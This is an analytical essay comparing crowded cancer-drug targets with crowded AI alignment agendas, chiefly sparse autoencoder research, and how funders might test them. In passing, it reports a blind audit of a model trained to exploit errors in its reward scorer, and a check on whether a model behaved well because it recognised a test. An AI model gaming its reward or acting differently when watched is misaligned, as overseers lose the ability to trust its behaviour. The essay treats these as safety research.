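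The earlier formula gives an estimate of how much another team would add, assuming each team has a 30% chance of success if the target is valid. Suppose that TIGIT had a 30% chance of being valid in 2021 and PD-1 a 90% chance in 2013. These are guesses, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. A sixth team would have added 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a first success on TIGIT and 4.5 points on PD-1. A sixteenth team would have added 0.04 points on TIGIT and 0.13 on PD-1. By comparison, the first team on an untouched target with a 10% chance of being valid adds 3 points.

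If a first drug for each target were worth the same, the sixth PD-1 team was right to choose PD-1, but the sixth TIGIT team could have done about twice as much good elsewhere. To justify choosing TIGIT, a TIGIT drug would have had to be worth about twice as much as the alternative for the sixth team, and about 70 times as much for the sixteenth. Newcomers in 2021 were somewhere between the sixth and sixteenth teams, with five TIGIT drugs already in phase 2 or later and 15 companies in clinical trials. Their best reason to join was having a clearly different drug or a different way of choosing patients.

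Testing drugs against PD-1 in 2013 looks justified partly because only a handful of companies were doing it. By the same calculation, the sixteenth PD-1 team adds very little, despite the much stronger evidence. So a favourable judgement of the companies in 2013 doesn't apply to the roughly 200 PD-1 drugs in development a decade later.

There had been no bad news yet in either case, so nobody could say how companies would respond to it. But an outsider could have looked at how they had scheduled their trials. When companies start many large trials at about the same time, as they did with TIGIT, they make most of their spending decisions before the first failure. The retreat from IDO drugs in 2018 was more encouraging, because it showed that cancer companies would sometimes abandon a fashionable target quickly.

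Hindsight makes these judgements all look easier than they were. In 2013 a sceptic could have cited decades of failed attempts at cancer immunotherapy, and if PD-1 had failed as a target, people would now find that argument convincing.

AstraZeneca's remaining TIGIT programme can be judged without hindsight. Its drug, rilvegostomig, blocks both TIGIT and PD-1 and has a weakened tail. OncologyPipeline's *Astra extends its big pivotal TIGIT plan* reports 11 phase 3 trials with more than 9,000 planned patients, almost double the number Roche treated. In an early trial without a control group, tumours shrank in 62% of patients with high PD-L1, according to OncologyPipeline's *Astra keeps pushing on with rilvegostomig*. That is close to the 66% that tiragolumab and atezolizumab achieved in similar patients before SKYSCRAPER-01 failed. The failure of Arcus's antibody is also evidence against the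 idea that a different tail will solve the problem.

With most rivals gone, AstraZeneca is duplicating very little, and joining two antibodies in one molecule may have effects that giving them separately doesn't. That could justify a few well-chosen trials, but it is harder to see why AstraZeneca needs 11 before it has a positive result. Some of them are also poor tests of blocking TIGIT. For example, one trial in bile duct cancer compares rilvegostomig plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone, so the drug could succeed there purely by blocking PD-1. AstraZeneca's *A Phase III, Randomized, Double-blind, Multicenter, Global Study of Rilvegostomig or Pembrolizumab* describes a better test, ARTEMIDE-Lung03, which will give 1,160 people with lung cancer either rilvegostomig or pembrolizumab, each with chemotherapy. Both groups will have PD-1 blocked, but only the rilvegostomig group will also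 have TIGIT blocked.

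## What could count as validation in alignment research

A drug company can test its target in a randomised trial that counts deaths, but AI alignment researchers have no equivalent test. The UK's AI Security Institute describes their field as the study of how to build AI systems that follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human control. An agenda, meaning a line of work with a shared method and central hypothesis, can become as crowded as a drug class, and critics make similar complaints about it.

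### Where the analogy with drugs strains

The harms that worry alignment researchers most would come from systems more capable than any that exist. Researchers can't run trials on these systems until someone builds them, and some of the feared outcomes would leave no chance of a second trial. They can only test a method on today's models and argue that the result will carry over to more capable ones.

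No regulator has to approve an alignment method before people rely on it. The FDA could reject sintilimab because the agency wanted a better comparison, but a reviewer can only ask an alignment researcher for one. Researchers also face little pressure from sales, because they give most of their methods away. AI companies presumably drop tools that don't help them, but outsiders seldom find out.

The models that alignment researchers study also change. AI companies replace their leading models within months, whereas a statin blocks the same enzyme today as it did in 1987. The AI Security Institute warns that methods that work on today's models may not work on future ones.

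In other ways, alignment researchers have an easier job than medical researchers. An experiment may take a day on one machine, and anyone can repeat it on a model that is free to download. Researchers can also plant a flaw in a model and check whether a method finds it, whereas doctors can't give patients a disease to test a drug. Alignment researchers could therefore reject bad ideas faster, if they run the tests.

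### Substitutes for a trial

Suppose an agenda rests on the hypothesis that its method can help people notice or prevent dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Four kinds of evidence, listed here from weak to strong, can substitute for an outcome trial.

| Evidence | Rough equivalent in medicine | What to expect if the hypothesis is false |
|---|---|---|
| A better score on the method's own metric | A change in a surrogate endpoint | The score could improve just as much |
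| Doing better than simple alternatives at a useful task | A trial against the standard treatment | The method would usually lose, with a few lucky wins |
| Finding a flaw that somebody else planted, without knowing what it is | A blinded trial | People who relied on the method would usually fail, but people with other tools might succeed |
| Repeating the success on newer models | A repeat of the trial in different patients | An early success that was luck, or peculiar to one model, would disappear |

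Even the strongest of these doesn't guarantee that a method will work on future systems, because they may differ from current ones. But a method that does worse than simple alternatives now is unlikely to be the best choice later, unless somebody can explain what will change.

### How sparse autoencoders work

Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is a good example to check against the list, because many groups worked on SAEs and several later tested them against simple alternatives.

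A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers want to use these to work out what the model is representing, but a single number often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the model has more concepts than numbers to store them in. It may therefore store each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern across the whole list, which can work because only a few concepts are active at once.

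An SAE is a small neural network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites an activation x as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Each d is a direction, and the z in front of it is the strength of that feature, which is zero for nearly all features at any moment. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a dictionary of 73,728 features for a model whose activations contain 2,304 numbers. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

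(reconstruction error)² + λ × (penalty for active features).

λ sets the tradeoff between the SAE's accuracy and using fewer features. Afterwards, another language model usually labels each feature based on the texts that activate it. If one feature turned out to represent deception, developers could watch for it, or turn it down and see how the model's behaviour changed.

The training formula rewards accurate reconstruction from few features. It contains no term for concepts or for whether the model itself uses those features. Reconstruction is therefore a surrogate endpoint, as lower LDL cholesterol was for statins.

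### Eight designs in fifteen months

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) lists eight sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Each changed either how active features are selected or how the SAE is trained. TopK, for example, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al.) reported a "Pareto improvement" over existing methods, meaning a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active features.

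These gains in reconstruction were probably real, but it's much less clear that they made SAEs more useful. Kantamneni and colleagues tested all eight designs on text classification and found a slight upward trend over time, too small to distinguish from chance. Their companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, concludes that reconstruction may not be a great proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

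All eight designs also came out before 2025, when the main tests comparing the method with simple alternatives appeared. This crowd therefore formed before anyone had validated the method, by the conditions for judging a crowd.

### Three tests against simple alternatives

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used SAEs to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. Some requests included a jailbreak, which is extra text meant to trick the model into complying. The hardest test used jailbreaks that the detector hadn't seen in training. The team hoped that a detector built from a few readable features would ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so work better on new jailbreaks.

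The simple alternative was a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples how to weight the numbers in an activation. It was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector using one SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples, and one using about 20 could fit them but did distinctly worse on new jailbreaks. Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activation, so the SAE had apparently lost information needed for the task.

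Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader test with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They measured the marginal value of SAEs to a researcher who already had several standard methods. On average SAEs didn't help, even when training examples were scarce or mostly of one kind. SAE detectors beat the alternatives on only 2.2% of tasks, which might happen by chance even if SAEs were useless.

A convincing label for a feature can mislead. One feature seemed to represent living rooms, and it scored 0.99 at recognising English sentences that contained the phrase "living room", where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, because the feature responded to the English phrase more than to the concept.

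The choice of alternative greatly affected the results. On 60 of the tasks, SAEs won 19.6% of the time when they could use the whole text and the alternative could use only the end of it. When the alternative could use the whole text too, SAEs won 8.7% of the time. The companion post says that promising results kept disappearing in this way, although its authors "really wanted SAEs to win".

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection. Steering a model means making it include a given concept in its answers. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score penalised failure on any of the three.

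| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Using a prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | 0.615 | – |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

Difference in means is a simple method that subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average activation on texts with it.

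Comparing the two SAE rows helps explain the failure. Using labelled examples to choose features raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad feature labels caused much of the poor detection score. But even then, SAEs only matched word counting at detection, and steering didn't improve.

An earlier update from Google DeepMind had named scaling up SAEs and studying their basic science as the team's two main goals, but Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority after seeing their own results and these others. They speculated that the field was "over-invested" in SAEs. Most companies working on TIGIT took years to make a similar decision.

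### What partly random SAEs can do

Korznikov and colleagues reported a troubling result in 2026 after measuring how well SAEs score when they can't learn properly. They trained some SAEs with fixed random directions, some with fixed random activation patterns, and some whose directions could move only a limited distance from a random start. If the usual scores measure whether an SAE has found the model's concepts, normal SAEs should score much higher than these.

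Normal SAEs did little or no better than partly random ones. They scored 0.90 against 0.87 for how well labels describe their features, 0.72 against 0.69 at classifying text with a few features, and 0.72 against 0.73 at making targeted changes to the model's answers. An SAE can evidently do well on these measures without having learned much about the model's concepts.

Some of the "partly random" SAEs could still learn a fair amount. Their directions could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Within that limit, a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its start. The good scores of these SAEs are therefore less damning than those of an SAE with a fixed part would be.

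Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could count how many an SAE recovered. In the more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while three newer designs, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, recovered 7–9%. Designs with the same surrogate score therefore differed roughly fivefold in what the score was supposed to measure. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, which is a safety concern if dangerous behaviour depends on something rare.

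### Better followers or a better surrogate?

SAE researchers have the equivalent of the later statins' lower LDL, but not of PROVE-IT, the trial that showed a benefit to patients.

Researchers may not even have the tools to recognise a better SAE. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the standard set of tests and found that two of them could give worse scores the longer an SAE trained. Chanin also trained four close variants of one design, each from three random starts. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different variant scored best for each random start, so an improvement reported from a single run could easily be noise.

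So the successive designs look mostly like progress on a surrogate, with at least one likely exception. Smith and colleagues credit Matryoshka SAEs with substantial progress on feature absorption, a fault in which a general feature does not activate because a more specific one has taken over part of its function. The designers had a known fault to fix, much as developers of GLP-1 drugs set out to reduce the number of injections.

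Defenders of SAEs can reply that the method was poorly tested. Wu and colleagues themselves thought shallow labels explained part of their result. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With the best-matched features, steering scored close to LoRA but still below prompting. This resembles the case of nivolumab in lung cancer, where a bad choice of patients may have hidden a good target.

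But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels on each site. They showed that some features steer well, but not that an SAE will contain the feature a safety researcher needs. Their method also requires labelled data, and doing without it was one of the main attractions of SAEs.

A better reply is that the 2025 tests measured the wrong thing. A linear probe can look only for a concept that someone has already thought of and collected examples of. An SAE might reveal something nobody was looking for, and a hidden danger in an AI system could well be of that kind. Some evidence supports this use. Using SAE features, Smith and colleagues found that their harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, which a detector could have exploited. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that exposed mislabelled grammar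 examples. But an ordinary probe could also find those errors, and Smith and colleagues think they could plausibly have found the formatting differences without SAEs, given more time.

### A blind audit

A test of discovery needs investigators who don't know what they are looking for. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, then asked several teams who didn't know this to work out what was wrong with the model. Most teams succeeded. Between them they used SAEs, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. Despite their pessimism, Smith and colleagues say this kind of investigation is the use of SAEs that excites them most.

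The audit is better evidence for discovery than any classification test, but it doesn't isolate what SAEs contributed. The team that failed could examine neither the model's internal activity nor its training data, so SAEs weren't the only thing it lacked. All the teams also investigated the same model. If its objective happened to be one that SAEs reveal easily, several teams would have succeeded because of the same coincidence.

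There is even less evidence from newer models. The 2025 tests and the main experiments of 2026 used models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, which came out in 2024. Researchers have trained SAEs on larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, but that shows only that the method can be applied to them.

### How independent are the judgements?

The tests behind three negative results in 2025 all used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a free collection that Google DeepMind released, so together they are weaker evidence than three independent tests would be. If those SAEs were poor, all three tests could have failed for that reason. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results with SAEs from another source, which makes that explanation less likely.

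The tests also had people in common. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worked on the harmful-request study and was senior author on the 113-task study. The latter came out of his stream of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Wu and colleagues thank him for advice on choosing features, and he co-authored four of the eight SAE designs. A shared mentor makes it more likely that the studies made the same mistakes, but this group had a stake in SAEs succeeding, so its negative results are easier to believe than a rival's would be.

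Funding is even more concentrated. The table gives figures, many of them estimates, from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers all of AI safety, including policy work and training.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected to give in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
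| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32m | about $138m |

Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the 2025 total and will probably provide about 54% in 2026. This funding is as concentrated as if it were split equally among about 1.8 funders in 2025 and about 3 in 2026. Each of these figures is one divided by the sum of the funders' squared shares.

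Even that overstates the number of separate judgements. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Some money appears twice because one funder passes it to another. But Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, so its share of AI safety funding in 2026 may be lower than 54%.

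Many recipients depend on several of the same funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a fund backed by an association of AI companies among one research group's supporters. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has £27 million in total and has awarded its first 60 grants. Its backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, so it doesn't represent a purely government view either.

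When one funder supports 50 groups working on an agenda, their number mostly reflects that funder's opinion. As in an information cascade, it would be a mistake to count them as 50 independent judgements that the agenda is promising. Shared funding doesn't necessarily prevent criticism, though. Open Philanthropy helped pay for AxBench, which reported some of the worst results for SAEs.

Philanthropists probably weren't the main cause of convergence on SAEs. Five of the eight designs came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and Nanda co-wrote two of the other three. The bulletin omits what AI companies spend on their own alignment research, so the funding table leaves out what may be the largest influence on which agendas become popular. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a forum analysis of how research directions spread, finds that technical work has concentrated around a few players, with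 Anthropic the most connected.

Researchers also read the same forums. The Google DeepMind results and the companion post to the 113-task study appeared there, so people across the field could learn of them quickly. That is useful when a post contains the evidence, because readers can judge it for themselves. But more people may hear that a respected team has moved away from SAEs than learn why. If everyone then abandoned SAEs because that team had, their agreement would be no better evidence about the method than their earlier enthusiasm was.

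### The case for convergence

Convergence on SAEs also had benefits that a scattered field might have missed. Because Gemma Scope was free, researchers at Stanford, MIT and the Technical University of Denmark could test SAEs without first training their own. Jørgensen and Hansen could run their experiment for most of the Stack Exchange sites within a day on a single server. Researchers working on SAEs also improved the standard test suite, which now includes a test based on the 113 tasks. Chanin found this test the most reliable of those he audited. If fewer people had used the same tools, the faults of SAEs might have taken much longer to emerge.

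This is a good argument for building shared tools and having enough teams to use them, but a weak one for developing a ninth design that again improves reconstruction.

People who expect very capable AI systems soon have another reason to converge. A new agenda may take years to produce anything usable, and by then it may be too late. But that risk has to be high to justify much more crowding. In the earlier example of ten teams and two approaches that serve the same need, the best split was eight teams on the favourite and two on the alternative. That split is still best if there is a 40% chance that the alternative will mature too late to matter. The chance would have to exceed about 70% to make it best to put all ten teams on the favourite.

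AI companies already use some of these methods. In its 2025 safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used SAE features to investigate whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. If companies are going to rely on a method for this, it's worth having several teams look for its faults, and each new assessment is a chance to see whether it works on a newer model. Adoption alone is weak evidence, since a company may use a tool mainly because its own staff built it. Evidence that an SAE had revealed a problem missed by methods that take less effort would be much stronger.

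## How an alignment funder could test a crowded agenda

Suppose 30 teams already work on an alignment agenda and 12 more apply for funding to join them. The funder must decide before it knows whether the agenda will succeed. But it has information that outsiders lack, because applicants will answer its questions, it keeps old proposals and progress reports, and it knows which projects it has rejected. It can use this information to check the conditions for judging a crowd.

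| What the funder checks | What efficient convergence predicts | What herding predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The original results behind the applications | Several, from different people, models and data | One or two that everybody cites |
| When teams joined | After a validating result, or earlier with evidence of their own | After a respected team joined or new money appeared |
| What the team would do otherwise | Another good project, with a reason why it would add less | Nothing in particular, or the next most popular agenda |
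| What would make the team stop | A result that could plausibly occur during the grant | Nothing specific, or a result that nobody will look for |
| Plans after earlier bad results | Changed where those results applied | Unchanged until a respected team leaves |
| The best rejected proposal elsewhere | Would add no more than the next grant here | May well add more |

Most of these checks are about why teams joined. Only the comparison with rejected proposals tests directly whether the next grant is efficient.

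### Tracing the evidence and dating entry

The funder could ask applicants to name the three results that most raised their confidence in the agenda, then trace each citation back to the original experiment. If 12 teams applied, their 36 answers might trace back to only four experiments. Some of those experiments might share a weakness, as several tests of sparse autoencoders did because they used the same released set.

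If n results are equally reliable and the errors in any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. Ten results with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth less than two. The funder can't measure ρ precisely, but it can ask which single mistake would make several of the results wrong.

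Citations can understate or overstate the evidence behind an application. Some applicants may cite the famous paper because reviewers know it, although their own unpublished experiments convinced them. Others may add a pilot study that would have gone well even if the agenda's hypothesis were false. The funder should give little weight to any result that would have been unsurprising if the hypothesis were false.

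A team's entry date is when it first committed staff or money, which may be a year before its first paper. The funder can compare this date with the dates of the original results and of events that carried no new evidence, such as a well-known laboratory's announcement or a new grant programme. A strong result may attract famous laboratories, money and newcomers within a few months, in which case the order of events does little to show why teams joined. The timing is more informative if teams rushed in after an announcement without results, or ignored a strong result from an obscure group. Applicants may remember being interested earlier than they were, so old proposals and code are better evidence than their recollections.

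### Asking about alternatives and stopping

The funder can ask a team what it would do if it couldn't work on the agenda, which helps estimate what other work the grant would displace. A team without a good answer may be following fashion, but it may also consist of specialists who have spent five years building one kind of tool and should keep using it.

Applicants will also try to guess what the funder wants to hear. The funder could give some successful applicants a real choice by offering the same money for whichever of two projects they prefer. If many switch away from the crowded agenda, they probably proposed it because they thought it was easier to get funded.

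A useful stopping condition includes a number and a date. For example, a team might agree to stop if, by the following June, its method has found fewer planted flaws in two new models than simple prompting has. Some teams will choose a test they can't fail, so the funder should ask outside reviewers how likely failure is. The funder could also pay the grant in instalments and offer a few months' salary to any team that stops for the agreed reason, since researchers may otherwise lose their jobs for reporting a failure.

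As with drug trials, one failure needn't be enough to stop a team, and a second attempt with a changed method could be reasonable.

The funder can also compare what teams planned before and after an earlier negative result. Few teams will probably have quit, since few of the drug projects in Krieger's data ended soon after a close rival's failure. Smaller changes, such as adding a tougher comparison or dropping a claim, are more informative. Teams' responses should also differ, because a failure that discredits one method may not affect another.

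However, teams that quit no longer apply, so looking only at current applicants will make researchers seem more stubborn than they are. Following up with all past grantees would avoid this. The funder should look at the work they did next, not just what they proposed, since rewriting a proposal is much easier than changing a project.

### Comparing the next grant with the best rejected one

Reviewers usually rate how good a proposal is, but the funder needs to know what it would add to work already under way. Proposals on a crowded agenda tend to be polished and use familiar methods, and they may score well but add little. The funder could show reviewers the weakest proposal it funded on the crowded agenda and the best proposal it rejected on any other topic, and ask which they would fund if they could fund only one.

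Some funders already have a list of suitable rejected proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends grants beyond what its donor funded, so that other donors can consider them.

Rejected proposals are a biased sample of the alternatives, because researchers seldom write proposals they expect a funder to turn down. If a funder has favoured one agenda for years, people with other ideas may have stopped applying, so its best rejected proposal may be much worse than the best available alternative. The funder could test for this with a short call for ideas outside the usual agendas.

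### When the funder made the crowd

A funder that provides much of a field's money may have created the crowd it is trying to judge. Suppose it chose an agenda on evidence that is right 60% of the time, and ten teams joined because it was paying. If it treats their decisions as ten independent signals of the same quality, it will put the odds in the agenda's favour at 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and be 98% confident. It should still be only 60% confident, because the teams' decisions add no evidence to its own.

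A funder can check whether its own funding drew teams to an agenda by counting the teams whose first grant for that work came from the funder, and those that joined soon after one of its calls for proposals. The remaining teams are better evidence that the agenda is promising, although some of their funders may have followed the first funder's lead. Staff who originally backed the agenda have a reputation to protect, so someone else should trace the evidence.

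### Keeping reviewers' judgements separate

Twelve reviewers provide twelve opinions only if they form them separately. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments in real competitions for medical research money. The 369 evaluators privately scored 97 proposals on a scale of eight or nine points. The researchers then showed most of them made-up scores, attributed to other reviewers, and let them revise their own. The made-up scores carried no information about the proposals.

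Evaluators who saw lower scores reduced their own by about 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by about 0.45, compared with evaluators who saw scores close to their own. Lane and colleagues conclude that criticism has more influence than praise, which would favour safe proposals with few obvious faults. This conclusion is less secure than the finding that evaluators move towards one another, because an evaluator who gives the top score can't see a higher one. Evaluators with middling scores could have seen either higher or lower ones, and their changes were much closer, at 0.63 down and 0.56 up.

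A funder can easily guard against reviewers deferring to one another by collecting private scores before any discussion and keeping them. Discussion may correct a misreading, so it makes sense to look at the scores from both before and after it. If everyone has moved towards one senior reviewer's score without giving a new reason, the private scores are probably the better guide.

Private scores can still share a bias. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) had 142 medical researchers each score 15 proposals, drawn at random from a pool of 150. They measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. After adjusting for the topic, the applicant's record and other features, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points lower than the least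 novel on a ten-point scale. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this penalty. Among conventional proposals, slightly more novel ones scored higher.

The size of this penalty is uncertain. The estimate comes from 689 of the 2,130 scores and depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, the penalty was only 0.25 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Because nobody can assign novelty to proposals at random, Boudreau and colleagues can't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average. The study is a good reason to check for a bias against novelty, but it doesn't justify adding 2.7 points to every unusual proposal.

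The study's result about expertise is firmer, because the researchers did assign evaluators at random. Evaluators scored the proposals closest to their own field about one point lower than the most distant ones. Specialists in a crowded agenda may therefore score its proposals lower than outsiders would, which works against crowding. For the same reason, the funder shouldn't compare specialists' scores for one agenda with outsiders' scores for another. It could give every reviewer some proposals from each agenda and compare each reviewer's own scores.

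### Giving grantmakers separate budgets

Funding agencies typically decide by averaging reviewers' scores. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) points out that this works against novel ideas, which are less likely to get consistently high ratings. If two of twelve reviewers give a proposal 9 and the other ten give it 3, its average is 4, and it loses to a proposal that everyone gives 5.

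One remedy is to let several grantmakers direct separate shares of the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does something close to this for the donor Jaan Tallinn. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve "recommenders" estimated how much good additional money would do for each applicant, discussed the applications and revised their estimates. Tallinn set the value of deferring to each recommender and could adjust the final amounts. According to the fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* (2021), the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund over projects that excite every recommender.

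The 2025 round recommended $34.33 million, of which $3.58 million, about a tenth, came through a simulated recommender that averaged the estimates of all twelve human recommenders. Of the roughly $1,014,000 recommended for PIBBSS, a research organisation, $1,002,000 came from the three recommenders on the "Freedom" track, $12,000 from the six on the main track and nothing from the simulated average. For FAR AI, another research group, the simulated average provided $676,000 of $919,000. A process that required broad agreement would probably have given PIBBSS far less, though conflicts of interest can also keep a recommender from supporting an applicant.

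Twelve recommenders are less independent than twelve funders would be. They talk to one another, and one donor supplies the money and decides how far to trust each of them. Over 95% of the applications in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's past rounds had already won a small preliminary grant from people chosen by Tallinn or the fund's advisers. But the fund changes its recommenders every round, which limits how long one person's taste can shape the field.

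Separate budgets also make it easier for bad proposals to find a supporter. If each of twelve grantmakers has an independent 5% chance of funding a bad proposal, there is a 46% chance that at least one will. Fixed budgets limit the damage, because a grantmaker who funds a bad project has less left for others. There is no good evidence yet on whether grants made from separate budgets achieve more than grants made by averaging.

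### Forecasting whether results will hold up

If an agenda depends on a few original results, the funder needs to know whether they would replicate. It can ask people to forecast this before paying for replications. For *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) set up markets on 44 psychology studies that other researchers were about to repeat. Each participant received $100 to trade contracts that paid $1 if a study replicated, so a contract's price was roughly the market's estimate of the probability of replication. Each of the two rounds had about 45 active traders, and nobody could bet on a replication they were working on.

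By the time of the analysis, 41 replications had finished and 16 had succeeded. Counting a price above 50% as a prediction of success, the markets were right for 29 of the 41, or 71%. The average of participants' private forecasts, given before trading began, was right for 23 of 40, or 58%. However, predicting that every study would fail would have been right 61% of the time, although nobody knew that in advance. Market prices were also too high, averaging 55% when 39% of the replications succeeded.

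Later projects narrowed the gap between markets and surveys. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* pools results from four projects, in which markets were right 73% of the time and surveys 66%. A private survey may therefore be good enough for a small funder. Markets need active traders and a question that somebody will settle on a clear date, and many claims in alignment research are too vague to be settled this way.

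Forecasts can also help a funder choose what to replicate. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 studies would replicate. The traders knew that the market prices would help determine which studies the team repeated. An alignment funder might begin by replicating a result that many applicants cite but forecasters doubt.

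Dreber and colleagues used the market prices to estimate how much a replication changes the probability that a hypothesis is true. The median hypothesis had a 9% chance of being true before the original study and 56% after it. After the replication attempts, the median was 98% for studies that replicated and 6% for those that didn't. These figures depend on assumptions about how reliably each study could detect a real effect, but they suggest that a funder can learn much more from a good replication than from another applicant citing the original paper.

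Replication shows only whether a result is real. A method could reliably produce the same result on today's models and still be useless for finding dangerous behaviour. Forecasters from the crowded field may also share its mistakes, so the funder should recruit some from outside the field.

### When a test is worth its cost

Suppose an agenda has a 50% chance of being valid. The next grant would return 10 units of research value if the agenda is valid and nothing if it isn't, while the best alternative would return 4 for certain. Funding the agenda immediately would return 0.5 × 10 = 5 units on average, which is more than the alternative.

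Now suppose that the funder can first pay 0.5 units for a test that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the agenda is valid. The test comes out positive half the time. A positive result raises the probability that the agenda is valid to 0.8, so the grant is worth 8 and the funder should make it. A negative result lowers the probability to 0.2, so the grant is worth only 2 and the funder should choose the alternative. Testing first is therefore worth

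0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 = 5.5.

The table shows how far each assumption can change, with the others fixed, before testing stops being the best choice.

| Assumption | Starting value | Fund the agenda without a test | Fund the alternative without a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the test | 0.5 | Above 1 | – |
| Accuracy of the test | 80% | Below 70% | – |
| Probability that the agenda is valid | 50% | Above 61% | Below 23% |
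| Return on the next grant if the agenda is valid | 10 | Above 15 | Below 6.25 |
| Return on the alternative | 4 | Below 3 | Above 7 |
| Value lost because the test delays the grant | 0% | Above 8% | – |

Delay is the easiest of these to overlook. When AI systems are changing quickly, the work might lose a tenth of its value while the funder waits. In that case, the funder should skip the test. Alternatively, it could reduce the loss by giving the team a small first instalment while the test runs.

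The return of 10 has to be what the next grant adds, given the teams already at work. If earlier teams have made most of the easy gains and the next grant would add only 5, a positive test would raise the grant's expected value only to 4, the same as the alternative. Testing would then waste money, and the funder should choose the alternative straight away.

The test must also be able to change the funder's decision. A funder that would support the agenda anyway gets 4.5 units from testing first, less than it would have got without the test. In this example, testing is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that the funder will act on a negative result. The funder should write down in advance what it will do after each result, preferably where applicants can read it.

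An easy test can be worse than no test. If the test still passes 80% of valid agendas but also passes 60% of invalid ones, as a score on the method's own metric might, testing first is worth only 4.7 units.

A single test sometimes informs many grants. If the funder is about to make ten similar grants, the test still costs 0.5 units but gains about one unit on each, so the net benefit is about 9.5 units, compared with 0.5 for a single grant. This calculation overstates the benefit for a crowded agenda, where each added grant is worth less than the one before. Even so, a large funder can afford better tests than a small one, and everyone else in the field can use the results.

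### What to do with the findings

| Finding | Response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The next grant would add more than the best rejected proposal elsewhere | Fund more teams | Popularity becomes even weaker evidence in the next round |
| The case depends on one or two results, and a fair test could change the decision | Pay for a test or replication | Delay, and the time of skilled researchers |
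| The agenda looks sound, but new proposals resemble existing work | Require a real difference | Applicants may invent superficial ones |
| Good alternatives exist, but reviewers disagree about them | Reserve a share of the budget | Some of the money will go to weak projects |
| Independent tests keep failing, and nobody can explain what would change | Stop | The field loses skills, and the agenda may have been valid |

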